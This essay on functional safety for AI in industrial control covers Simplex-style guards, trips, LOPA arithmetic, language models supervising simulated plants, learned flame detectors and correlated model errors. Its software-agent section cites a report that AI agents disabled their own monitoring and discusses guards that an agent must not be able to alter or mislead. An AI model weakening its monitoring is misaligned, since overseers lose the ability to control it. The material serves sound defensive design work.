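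The argument that "self-evolving" covers frozen neural networks stretches the wording. A frozen network does not evolve any more than a compiled program does, and legislators could have left out "self-evolving" if they had wanted to cover all machine learning. The argument still has some force, because a frozen network can be just as hard to analyse as one that continues to learn. The word "partially" also leaves room for dispute, so a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that frozen networks are excluded without first asking an assessment body.

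On the narrow reading, the regulation fits badly with TR 5469. The regulation allows a component that keeps learning to perform a safety function if an outside body approves it, but TR 5469 covers online learning only at level D, outside the safety function. The table would therefore not help the assessors judge such a component. On the broad reading, many of the components would be Class II, and TS 22440 could give the assessors some guidance.

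KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article from a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, reports that an EU regulation published on 24 July 2026 amends the AI Act. The requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers won't have to meet two overlapping sets. According to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update*, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. Third-party assessment may therefore be compulsory for about a year and a half before those requirements exist.

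## Putting an AI controller behind a conventional trip

TR 5469 does not settle how to justify a learned trip, but a plant can avoid the problem by using AI only for ordinary control. On the example vessel, a neural network would adjust the outlet valve, and the conventional trip would stay unchanged.

### AI as ordinary control software

On this view, the process standards already contain a workable template for AI. Plants give unproven control software little or no credit for reducing risk and base the safety claim on an independent trip. A neural network could replace that software on the same terms. Nobody would have to explain its weights or prove that it rarely fails, because the trip is there to act when it does.

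*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes this arrangement for machine learning in general. An independent monitor checks the learned component's output or the behaviour of the equipment it controls. If the monitor detects danger, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. Engineers also have to find and remove causes that could disable both parts and failures that could spread from one to the other. The learned component then counts as non-safety-related, and the monitor has to meet the SIL that the component would otherwise have needed.

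The argument applies to anything engineers cannot verify, including people. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, uses the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can certify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

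Process safety specialists seem to expect most AI to stay outside the trip. In *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation for process safety engineers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) foresee AI as part of a SIF only "in rare cases". Putting an AI controller behind a conventional trip is attractive because it uses equipment that plants already own. Whether this is sufficient depends on how often the AI makes the trip act and whether the trip can handle the situations the AI creates.

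### Switching, limiting and voting

A trip usually stops production, so it is an expensive way to correct a controller's mistakes. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, describes three designs that can catch many mistakes earlier:

- **Switching to a backup.** A monitor watches the AI's inputs, outputs or internal activity. If it finds something abnormal, such as a combination of flow and temperature that never occurred in the training data, it hands control to a conventional controller or simply cuts the power.
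- **Limiting the output.** Conventional logic works out which commands are safe at the moment and holds the AI to that range. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage.
- **Voting.** Several models process the same situation, and a voter combines their answers.

Voting is the hardest of these to rely on because separately developed programs often fail on the same inputs, and separately trained models may too.

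Limits are simpler, but they are difficult to set. If they are very tight, the AI does little more than imitate the limiter, so the plant gains nothing from it. A fixed range of commands also works badly when the process responds slowly. Closing the vessel's outlet valve slightly may be harmless at 30 bar but dangerous at 39 bar with the pressure already rising, so the limits have to depend on the plant's state. TR 5469 suggests methods from control theory that identify a region the plant cannot leave as long as the commands stay within certain bounds. These regions tend to be smaller than necessary, so the limiter may block some harmless commands.

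Control must switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the plant to safety. The monitor also needs a dependable sign of trouble. A neural network's own confidence is a poor sign because, as TR 5469 warns, networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. Developers may use a second learned model as the monitor, but they must then justify its independence from the first.

### The Simplex architecture

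The switching design predates today's neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex, an architecture for upgrading industrial software while it runs. In one of its anecdotes, a factory turned down a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the PLC code had stopped production. With Simplex, the factory could try new code and fall back on the old code if anything went wrong.

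The scheme sorts a plant's states into three groups. In operational states the plant does its job, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between the two. If the example vessel normally runs below 35 bar and bursts at 50, the pressures in between are hazardous and the safety margin is 15 bar.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the idea to neural networks. Their version has a high-performance controller, which is the network, a simple safe controller, and a safety monitor that chooses between them. In full, each control cycle works as follows:

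1. The monitor reads the state of the system.
2. It predicts the state that would follow if the network's next command took effect.
3. It checks whether the safe controller could still recover from that state. Engineers work out the region of recoverable states in advance.
4. If recovery is possible, the command goes through. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.
5. The network regains control once the system is well inside the recoverable region.

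One of their test systems was a pole balanced on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the monitor treats it as recoverable if

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that the engineers calculate for the safe controller. The network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 2 because computing time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious. This caused no trouble in their tests, but they say that a guarantee of stability requires it.

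The monitor checks only whether a command might lead to instability. If it might, the monitor rejects it, and otherwise it gives the command what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt". Engineers therefore need to understand the safe controller thoroughly, but not the network. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

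A trip resembles a very simple Simplex architecture. Its monitor compares one pressure with one limit, and its safe controller can only close a valve.

### How far ahead a guard has to look

A guard proved safe in theory may still fail on real equipment. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex guard on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Two conventional path-following controllers served as backups, separately and together. Every 50 milliseconds, the guard predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and checked whether a backup could recover from there. The researchers reversed the steering commands to create dangerous situations.

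In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The researchers then drove the physical robot around circles of three sizes with each of the three backup arrangements.

| Look-ahead | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 9 of 9 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 9 of 9 | 2.31 m |
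| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 2 of 9 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0 of 9 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the guard intervened too late. Making it look further ahead solved the problem, but the researchers found the right distance by experiment, which weakens the claim to a formal guarantee.

They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot along an urban test track while the guard looked 12 steps ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The guard took over about once per run, never for much more than a second. This is encouraging, but three runs are few, and in the earlier tests the robot stayed within the limit every time only when the guard looked 15 steps ahead.

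### A language model supervising a chemical plant

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) is closer to process safety. It put language models in charge of a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a standard benchmark with a reactor, a separator and a stripper that purifies the liquid product. The models could change the targets of the control loops, switch on additional loops that engineers had already designed, or start approved procedures, but they could not move valves directly. A conventional program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, simulated the next six hours. Behind these checks, interlocks tripped the plant if the reactor's pressure or temperature was too high or a vessel's level went out of range.

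Each controller ran three times in each of 13 scenarios, and each run lasted 48 simulated hours. In five of the scenarios, the best response was to do nothing.

| Controller | Runs that ended in a trip | Needless interventions when no action was best |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops | 15 of 39 | 0 of 15 |
| Full conventional control | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 |
| Rule-based supervisor | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 |
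| Language models (four set-ups) | 3 of 156 | 40 of 60 |

The share of runs that ended in a trip was 38% with basic loops and 2% with the models. Full conventional control did at least as well as the models. The difference between the models and full conventional control could be luck, since a controller that trips in 2% of runs has almost an even chance of completing 39 runs without a trip.

The kind of trip also changed, which matters more for safety. With basic loops, all 15 trips came from high reactor pressure. With the language models, all three came from the liquid level in the stripper, and two of them occurred in runs that the basic loops completed safely. In one of these, the feed composition was varying in a way the basic loops could handle, but the model GLM-5.2 diagnosed a more serious fault and made five changes in under six hours. Together, the changes set off a slow oscillation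 that drained the stripper about seven hours after the last one. Each change had passed the checks, which considered only one change at a time.

The study probably overstates the guard's effectiveness, because the simulator that checked the proposals used the exact state of the plant and the exact disturbance. The guard's contribution is also unclear, because one model, Claude Sonnet-5 at its high reasoning setting, avoided every trip both with and without the checks.

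In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) found a similar blind spot on a simulated distillation column. A language model set purity targets every five minutes, and a gate simulated 30 minutes of operation under each target and checked the result against nine limits. Sometimes the model's targets followed the plant as it drifted away from the specification. The gate accepted the first steps because each looked harmless on its own. When it did intervene, it held the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and rejected the model's attempt to return to the specification. The gate still kept the drift within bounds. At the worst-affected operating point, it reduced the 95th percentile of the control error from 11.5 to 0.77.

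### The cost of more frequent demands

For a trip that seldom has to act,

accident frequency = demand rate × PFDavg

Suppose the trip on the vessel has a PFDavg of 0.005 and the demand rate is 0.1 a year. Accidents then occur at a rate of 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. If a new AI controller raises the demand rate to one a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, at 0.005 a year or once in 200 years, even though the trip still passes its tests and keeps its SIL 2 rating. To restore the original accident frequency by improving the trip alone, the trip would need a PFDavg of 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

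The increase would be easy to overlook, because a LOPA team might copy the usual figure for a control loop, 0.1 a year, into the row for the new controller, where it would not look wrong.

A Simplex-style backup controller is an alternative to a better trip. As ordinary control software, it can earn an RRF of at most 10, and only if it is separate enough from the AI. That would be just enough here:

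1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

When the BPCS starts the event, IEC 61511 allows credit for only one BPCS protection layer. The backup would be that layer, so the plant could not also take credit for an operator alarm in the same system.

At higher demand rates, the simple formula exaggerates. With yearly tests, a PFDavg of 0.005 corresponds to one dangerous fault in 100 years. Each fault can cause at most one accident before someone discovers and repairs it, so accidents cannot happen more often than once in 100 years, however many demands there are. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, and λ and τ are the fault rate and test interval as before, the accident frequency is about

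λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

| Demands per year | Accidents per year, simple formula | Accidents per year, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |

When a trip faces well over one demand a year, engineers have to rate it by its dangerous failures per hour rather than by its probability of failing on demand. One dangerous failure in 100 years is about 1.1 per million hours, which is only SIL 1 on that scale. By causing more demands, the AI controller could therefore lower the trip's rating without affecting any of its parts.

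Demands are at least much easier to count than accidents. If three identical vessels ran for a year without a demand, the arithmetic for failure-free tests would put the demand rate below one per vessel-year at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1 would take 30 vessel-years without a demand, and retraining the network would restart the count.

A learned controller might also reduce demands on the trip, as the language models did compared with basic loops. If the rate fell to 0.02 a year, accidents would happen once in 10,000 years on average. A plant should therefore measure the demand rate before it relies on the old trip, but the calculation is not an argument against AI controllers as such.

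### Demands outside the trip's design

PFDavg does not cover demands that would defeat a trip in perfect order.

Some demands develop too quickly for the trip to stop them. Suppose the trip acts at 40 bar, the vessel bursts at 50, and the trip needs ten seconds to stop the inflow. If one outlet valve sticks shut and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, it peaks at about 45 bar. A controller that shut both outlets while increasing the inflow might raise the pressure by 2 bar per second. The pressure would then reach 50 bar five seconds after the trip acted, while the inlet valve was still closing.

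If a share s of the demands is of this kind, the accident frequency becomes

demand rate × [(1 − s) × PFDavg + s]

Suppose a trip has one demand a year and a PFDavg of 0.005. If it cannot stop 1% of demands even when it works, the accident frequency triples, from 0.005 to 0.015 a year. Two thirds of those accidents would happen with the trip working perfectly, so a more reliable trip could prevent at most the other third.

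An AI controller may also place demands on a different trip. A plant whose history resembled that of the basic loops in Alhazmi's study would put its best protection on reactor pressure. It might build the stripper level trip only to SIL 1, because nobody expected it to act often. If an AI controller reduced the pressure demands but created level demands, the total number of trips could fall while the risk rose.

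A LOPA table can miss these cases because its initiating events are usually single failures, such as a valve that sticks or a pump that stops. A controller that sets a dozen valves can combine movements in ways that no row covers. The hazard analysis for an AI controller should therefore consider the worst combination of commands it can send. A safety cage, which limits the controller's output, makes this analysis much easier and is therefore useful even on a plant that already has a trip.

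### Four conditions for the scheme

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify in such an architecture. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the guard, the guard must act in time, and it must keep working despite the faults that its designers have assumed. This presupposes that the guard has something safe to do and can tell when to do it. An AI controller behind a conventional trip therefore needs:

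- a safe state that the guard can bring about without the AI's help;
- a measurable limit that reliably separates safe conditions from dangerous ones;
- enough time between reaching the limit and suffering harm;
- a guard that the controller cannot alter, switch off or mislead.

### A chemical reactor

A reactor with a heat-producing reaction can usually meet all four conditions, although each takes some work.

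The safe state is a cool reactor with no incoming feed. Closing the feed valve may not be enough, because the material already inside keeps reacting. The trip may also have to start emergency cooling, which needs its own reliable supply of water and power.

Temperature and pressure can be measured, but a trip limit on them must also leave room for normal operation. In Rosenthal's study, the required product purity lay exactly on one of the gate's limits, so at one operating point the gate rejected the correct target at the first step, and all 50 runs ended there. Operators of a real plant might well bypass such a gate.

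Time is a more serious constraint, since a runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Designers have to set the temperature limit low enough for cooling to work even in the fastest runaway the AI's commands could produce.

Protecting the guard mostly means separating it from the controller, as with any trip. Nesti and colleagues partly separated the two on a single computer, using software that divides it into two isolated parts. In their second test system, a small rover, the neural network ran in one part and the guard in the other, and only the guard could control the motors. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network could command, the guard slowed the rover near the walls and it completed its course. But the network and the guard used distances from the same laser scanner, so a faulty scanner could have given both wrong readings. A process plant would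 avoid this by giving the trip its own sensor.

### A general-purpose software agent

A software agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on computers by writing code, running commands and using websites. It meets the conditions for only some of its actions.

Pausing the agent is often safe, but stopping it halfway through moving a customer database may leave neither copy complete. The crane whose emergency stop drops the load has a similar problem. Restoring a backup can recover deleted files, but it cannot recall a sent email.

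Some limits are easy to check, such as a cap on the amount of money spent or the number of files deleted. Others can't be checked with a simple measurement. For example, an email that reveals a trade secret may be short, polite and addressed to a permitted recipient. A second AI model could read the email before it is sent, but it would also be a learned component and might miss the same things as the first model.

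An agent can delete thousands of files in a second, but the computer can hold each command until a check is complete. This is an advantage over a physical process, where the pressure in a vessel keeps rising during the check. Sha illustrates such a check with a fast but unverified sorting program. A small verified program prevents the sorting program from adding or changing items and confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. A bank could similarly check a payment against a spending limit, but judging whether a long piece of code is harmless may be as hard as writing it.

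The guard is vulnerable if it runs on the same computers as the agent, with the same permissions. OpenAI has reported cases of its agents weakening their own monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). A better design would put the guard on a separate machine, with passwords the agent cannot obtain, and make the guard the only route to anything valuable. The agent could then propose a payment but could not make it except through the guard.

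Conventional guards therefore suit agents with narrow powers that can be checked. As an employer wants an agent to do more of what a person could do at a computer, such a guard can cover fewer of the agent's actions.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, equipment and procedures that detect an attack, convey a leader's decision, and launch weapons or hold them back. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people. The states that own the weapons also see a hazard in failing to carry out a legitimate order, because an enemy that expected such a failure might be more willing to attack.

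A trip depends on one action always being safe. On the vessel, a false trip loses some production, so designers can let either of two sensors close the valve and accept more false trips. With a launch decision, making one kind of error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose each of two independent checks wrongly approves a launch in 1% of false alarms and wrongly blocks it in 5% of real cases.

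| Rule | Wrongly approves | Wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1% | 5% |
| Both checks must approve | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either check may approve | 1.99% | 0.25% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any pair of independent checks. The choice between these rules depends on how a government weighs the two disasters, so engineers can't make it on technical grounds.

The other conditions are also hard to meet. No single measurement shows whether an attack is under way. People have to infer it from satellites, radar and the political situation, and they may have only minutes to do so. An independent guard would probably have to use much of the same data as the AI.

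The strongest reply is that a mistaken launch is so much worse than a missed one that blocking should count as the safe state. A physical barrier that the AI cannot alter could then keep its commands from reaching the weapons unless authorised people act. This is a good reason to build such a barrier, which would deal with the most direct danger, but it would guard only against commands. An AI system that sorts warning data could report an attack that is not happening, and people would then open the barrier themselves. It could also dismiss a real attack as noise, leaving no command for the barrier to check.

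## Putting a learned component inside the safety function

A conventional trip acts when a measurement, such as the pressure in the example vessel, crosses a limit. Some hazards have no such measurement. A fire at the pump beneath the vessel appears as a flickering pattern of light, and welding or sunlight on a wet floor can look similar. To trip on such a fire, engineers may need a model that has learned to tell flames from similar-looking light, and that model then becomes part of the safety function.

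Engineers disagree about whether to allow a learned component inside a safety function. Some would extend the graded approach of IEC 61508 with requirements for data, testing and monitoring. Others would exclude learned models because they think the approach depends on properties that such models lack.

### Extension or exclusion

ISO and IEC are pursuing the extension through TR 5469 and TS 22440. The German standards bodies DIN and DKE have called for a "horizontal basic AI safety standard", according to a Siemens Mobility article on railway technology. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA began working with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz in 2019, and together they published one of the first catalogues for auditing AI.

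Supporters' best argument for a learned flame detector is that the alternative may be worse. A plant that rejects it still has to detect fires, perhaps with a simpler device that mistakes welding for flames. False trips are expensive, and staff who are tired of them may bypass the detector. Supporters can add that ordinary software also gets its SIL by judgement, so it would be inconsistent to demand proof of a failure rate only from learned models.

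Those who favour exclusion can reply that a reviewer can compare a line of ordinary code with a sentence in the specification and check whether they match, but can't do this with a neural network because its weights don't correspond to any sentence. Rules about data give developers more to do without making that comparison possible, and engineers have even less experience linking such rules to failure rates. Analog Devices leaned towards exclusion with its broad reading of IEC 61508, while Myklebust and colleagues take the milder view that AI will seldom be part of a SIF.

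The dispute therefore turns on whether data and tests can replace a specification that people can check.

### Four properties of safety software

The techniques in IEC 61508-3 are meant to produce software with a correct specification, no design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour. TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, lists five problems in checking learned models against these aims: the models are not specified in advance, developers cannot separate one behaviour from another, tests cover too little, outputs are hard to predict, and conditions drift after training.

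The most obvious gap is the missing specification. An engineer can write that the pressure trip must close the valve above 40 bar, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are fires, so the choice of training data takes the place of a written rule. Developers can still specify the task, for example by requiring the detector to recognise a heptane fire of a given size at 60 metres within 12 seconds. TR 5469 points to existing standards that define the detection of people in measurable terms, whatever technology the device uses. Engineers can check such requirements, but only under the conditions they test.

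Design faults are a harder problem, and they are the strongest argument for keeping learned components out of the safety function. If the pressure trip mishandles an invalid reading, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and usually show that the rest of the program still works as before. If a network misses fires in front of a setting sun, there is no single faulty weight to correct. Developers can add sunset fires to the data and train again, but this may change how the network handles every other kind of fire, so they have to repeat all the tests. Recorded fires make that easy, but the new weights may contain a fault that none of the recordings reveals.

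On simplicity the result is mixed. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive, because it mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. *Flame detection system* (2007), a patent for an infrared flame detector, describes a network with only four to eight neurons between its inputs and outputs. But each of its four optical sensors supplies 512 inputs, so eight neurons need

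4 × 512 × 8 = 16,384 weights

An engineer could read the code for a learned fire detector in minutes and still not know which fires it would miss, because its behavior also depends on its learned weights. Networks that process camera images often have millions of them.

A network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input, usually in about the same time. Many ordinary programs have less regular timing. But engineers can't predict how the network will respond to a new image, and a small change to a familiar image sometimes reverses the answer.

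### Which techniques carry over

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 and comments on how each entry applies to AI. These are some of its comments:

| Technique | Application to AI |
|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes, guaranteed cycle time, static resource allocation | Apply as for other software |
| Black-box testing, impact analysis, configuration management | Apply as for other software |
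| Fault detection | Also check whether operating conditions have shifted |
| Graceful degradation | Use when the output becomes less certain |
| Limit on module size | Limit nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Diverse redundancy | Vary the training data as well as the software |
| Language subset, coding standards | Very difficult for the model, but suitable for the libraries that run it |
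| Formal proof | Possible for parts, but hardly for the whole application |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

Most techniques that apply unchanged concern the equipment and procedures around the network. For example, an error-detecting code can show that a weight has changed in memory, but not that the weight was badly chosen.

Some techniques still apply but reveal much less. Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. In ordinary code, low coverage shows that the tests have missed some branches. A typical network has few branches or none, so a test with a single image may run every line and give 100% coverage. TR 5469 says that coverage is less expressive for a model than for traditional code.

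The annex rejects stateless design without giving a reason, which is puzzling. A stateless program is easier to test because it keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Many image networks work this way once their weights are fixed, so the technique seems to suit them better than it suits most ordinary software.

A note also limits the whole annex to Class I, meaning AI that existing standards already cover. A large image network would be in Class II at best, so the annex's many "applicable" entries are weak support for putting one in a trip.

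### A flame detector on the example vessel

Suppose a camera films the pump beneath the vessel, and a neural network examines the images. If the network detects a flame, the logic solver closes the inlet valve so that the vessel stops feeding the fire. This safety function has to meet SIL 2.

No camera maker has published enough detail to follow such a product from design to use, but a similar product is well documented. The FL4000H, from the American company General Monitors, uses a neural network to classify signals from four infrared sensors rather than from a camera. General Monitors cites the 2007 patent for it. The safety company MSA, which bought General Monitors in 2010, now also sells a successor, the FL5000. According to the maker's article in Chromatography Today, the FL5000 combines three neural networks.

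The specification has to state which fires the detector must recognise, how quickly, and in what surroundings. MSA's *Operating Manual FL5000 Multi-Spectrum Flame Detector* (2024) shows how much the surroundings matter. All the tests below used a heptane fire about 30 centimetres square, with the detector at its highest sensitivity.

| Condition | Distance at which the detector recognised the fire |
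|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 95 m |
| 45° to one side | 34 m |
| Arc welding 3 m from the detector | 24 m |
| Flickering reflected sunlight | 9 to 12 m |

The manual reports this test at 24 metres and does not state that the detector fails beyond that distance during welding. But an engineer who relied on the 95-metre figure would have no evidence that the detector would detect a fire at that range while someone is welding nearby, and welding can cause fires. The specification for the camera should therefore use the range in the worst permitted conditions, or the plant should forbid those conditions while it relies on the detector.

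TR 5469 suggests four checks for the data. Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis should have matching data. The data should cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, and the dataset should be large and diverse enough. The model's answers should stay stable under small input changes that a person would ignore. For the camera, one scenario might be a leaking pump seal that catches fire, with variations for night, fog, steam, a partly hidden flame and a worker in an orange jacket.

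The developers of the infrared detector used far simpler data. The patent lists butane lighters, a propane torch, heptane fires, welding, a hotplate, waving hands, vibration and a hot oven. It states that training on butane, propane and heptane was enough to detect "all other flames", but gives no figures to support this. MSA's manual offers some evidence for the successor, with test distances for 22 fuels. The successor doesn't detect them all equally well, since its range at high sensitivity falls from 95 metres for heptane to 43 for crude oil.

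Infrared sensors also make fire easier to detect. The designers chose wavelengths at which burning hydrocarbons radiate strongly, so the detector relies partly on known physics. A network trained on ordinary video may learn to rely on any feature that happens to accompany fire in the training data, such as a test site's concrete wall.

Testers should use fires that played no part in training, and preferably work in a separate team. The patent falls short of this because it describes checking the network on a subset of its training data, although it also mentions field tests. Developers also have to choose what to measure. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides on TR 5469, lists measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. For a trip, the sequence matters most. A network that misses the flame in a third of the images may still recognise every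 fire within ten seconds, while one that does better on single images may miss a few fires completely.

Each fire therefore counts as one test. A 30-second video at 25 images a second contains 750 images, but they are too alike to count as separate tests. By the formula for failure-free demands, showing a miss probability below 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 300 fires without a miss. At four staged fires a day, that would take 75 working days, and the 3,000 fires needed for 0.001 would take about three years. Testing for SIL 2 is therefore expensive but possible, while SIL 3 would probably require simulated fires. The developers would then have to show that the network responds to simulated flames as it does to real ones.

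Technicians routinely test the infrared detectors in the plant with a lamp that imitates a flame. In the patent's design, the network switches to a separate set of weights for this test, so a successful test would show that the sensors and electronics work, but not that the network would recognise a fire with its normal weights. The camera would need a test that uses its normal weights, such as playing recorded fires into its input, along with a check that the weights haven't changed.

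Any retraining restarts the count of failure-free fires. TR 5469 recommends deciding during safety planning which events may lead to a change and what the team must then do. Access matters too, because the patent's design lets a central computer send new weights to every detector over a data link. If a plant used that feature, one bad update could disable all its flame detectors at once.

Even ordinary settings need control. The FL5000 leaves the factory with Bluetooth switched on, and it cannot detect fires while Bluetooth is active, which can be for up to three minutes after startup. The manual recommends password protection against accidental or deliberate changes. Staff could also change the network's input by turning the camera, fitting another lens or updating the firmware that adjusts the exposure. The plant should treat each of these changes as a modification of the trip, even though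 the network itself stays the same.

### When conditions drift from the tests

The 300 fires support a claim only for a similar mix of fires. Suppose a more ambitious developer has tested 3,000 fires without a miss, which supports a miss probability of 0.001. If the plant then changes, but no kind of fire becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests, the miss probability is at most

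k × 0.001

For example, fires seen against reflected sunlight might have made up 1% of the tests. If a new metal roof raises their share to 20%, k is 20 and the limit becomes 0.02, which supports only SIL 1. The detector may still recognise every such fire, but only 30 of the 3,000 tests included one, and 30 successes cannot support a claim that the miss probability is below 0.1.

For a kind of fire that never appeared in the tests, k has no upper limit. A plant might start to use hydrogen, whose flame is almost invisible in daylight. According to *Flame detection system*, hydrogen flames radiate at 2.9 microns and hydrocarbon flames at 4.3. None of the four sensors in the patent's main example detects 2.9 microns, and hydrogen is not among the 22 fuels in MSA's manual. Successful tests with heptane, however many, would not show whether such a detector, or the camera, could protect the new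 equipment.

A pressure trip is less exposed to this kind of change, because 40 bar is the same pressure whatever caused it. Such a change can still make the trip fail, for instance if a new product clogs its sensor, but engineers can list most of the ways this might happen.

The plant may go years without a fire, so it can't discover drift by counting missed fires and has to watch for changes in the conditions instead. The FL5000 does this for one known problem, a dirty window. Every two minutes it checks whether its own light can still pass through the window, and it reports a fault if dirt blocks the light for four minutes. Such checks are easy to justify when engineers know what to look for.

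To catch unforeseen changes, a second program could compare new images with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. If that alarm trips the plant, every foggy morning may cause a shutdown. If it only alerts an operator, the plant runs with a possibly unreliable detector until someone responds. The program may also miss a change that makes the network err. Monitoring can therefore shorten the time a plant runs outside the tested conditions, but the test results still don't apply during that time.

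### Two learned detectors

A second detector might catch fires that the first one misses, but both may miss some of the same fires. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and recent studies have found the same tendency in learned models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

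| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm agreed more often than random guesses would. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm data, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Buying models from two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

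Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites work that found agreement above chance even when researchers calculated chance separately for each pair. For a trip, an image that leads every model to the same mistake is a common cause of failure, whether the fault lies in the models or in the image.

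Multiple-choice results don't carry over directly to flame detectors. A detector has only two answers, so two detectors that are both wrong about the same image always agree. What matters is how often the second misses a fire that the first has missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each detector misses one fire in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If the second misses half of the fires that the first misses, both miss one in 200, and adding the second detector has only halved the risk of missing a fire. Measuring this overlap takes a lot of data, because a test with 3,000 fires would produce only about 30 misses by the first detector on which to judge the second.

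Evidence from other kinds of models also gives reason for caution. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) simulated three situations with real-world data. They found substantial correlations between the models' errors, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks). Two makers of fire cameras could easily train on the same public videos.

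Nogueira and colleagues tested AI-written programs and found that mixing different models helped more than varying the programming language or the instructions. But the best pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while the better of its two models scored 0.98 alone, so adding a second model can lower reliability. This is less of a concern for a trip that acts when either detector recognises a fire, because a weaker second detector cannot make the trip miss more fires, though it can cause more false trips.

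The same models may also help to build and test the detector. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the danger of this in software security, where one family of models may write the code, defend it and search it for flaws. A flaw in their shared blind spot passes all three stages. If one model labelled the fire videos and generated the test scenes, a kind of flame it failed to recognise could be missing from both. TR 5469 gives a similar warning about comparing models trained on data from the same source.

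A detector that works on a different physical principle complements the camera better. For instance, a pressurised plastic tube above the pump would melt in a fire and release its air, and the drop in pressure could close the inlet valve without any software. Fog or reflected sunlight would not affect the tube. If it missed one fire in 20, independently of the camera, both would miss one fire in 2,000. The camera would still be useful because it might recognise a small fire before the tube melted.

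### Certified products

In practice, neural networks are no longer completely excluded from safety functions, because assessors have already accepted one in a flame detector. According to General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009), FM Approvals, an American certification body, certified these detectors to the first three parts of IEC 61508. The manual rates a single detector for SIL 3 and classes it as Type B. The certification came more than 14 years before TR 5469 appeared.

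The manual attaches several conditions and assumptions:

- The detector serves a low-demand function.
- Technicians test it every 90 days and repair faults within four hours.
- The safety function does not include the digital communication links.
- Nothing blocks the detector's view, and staff clean the window and check the sensitivity regularly.
- After a power interruption, staff confirm that the sensitivity setting has not changed.

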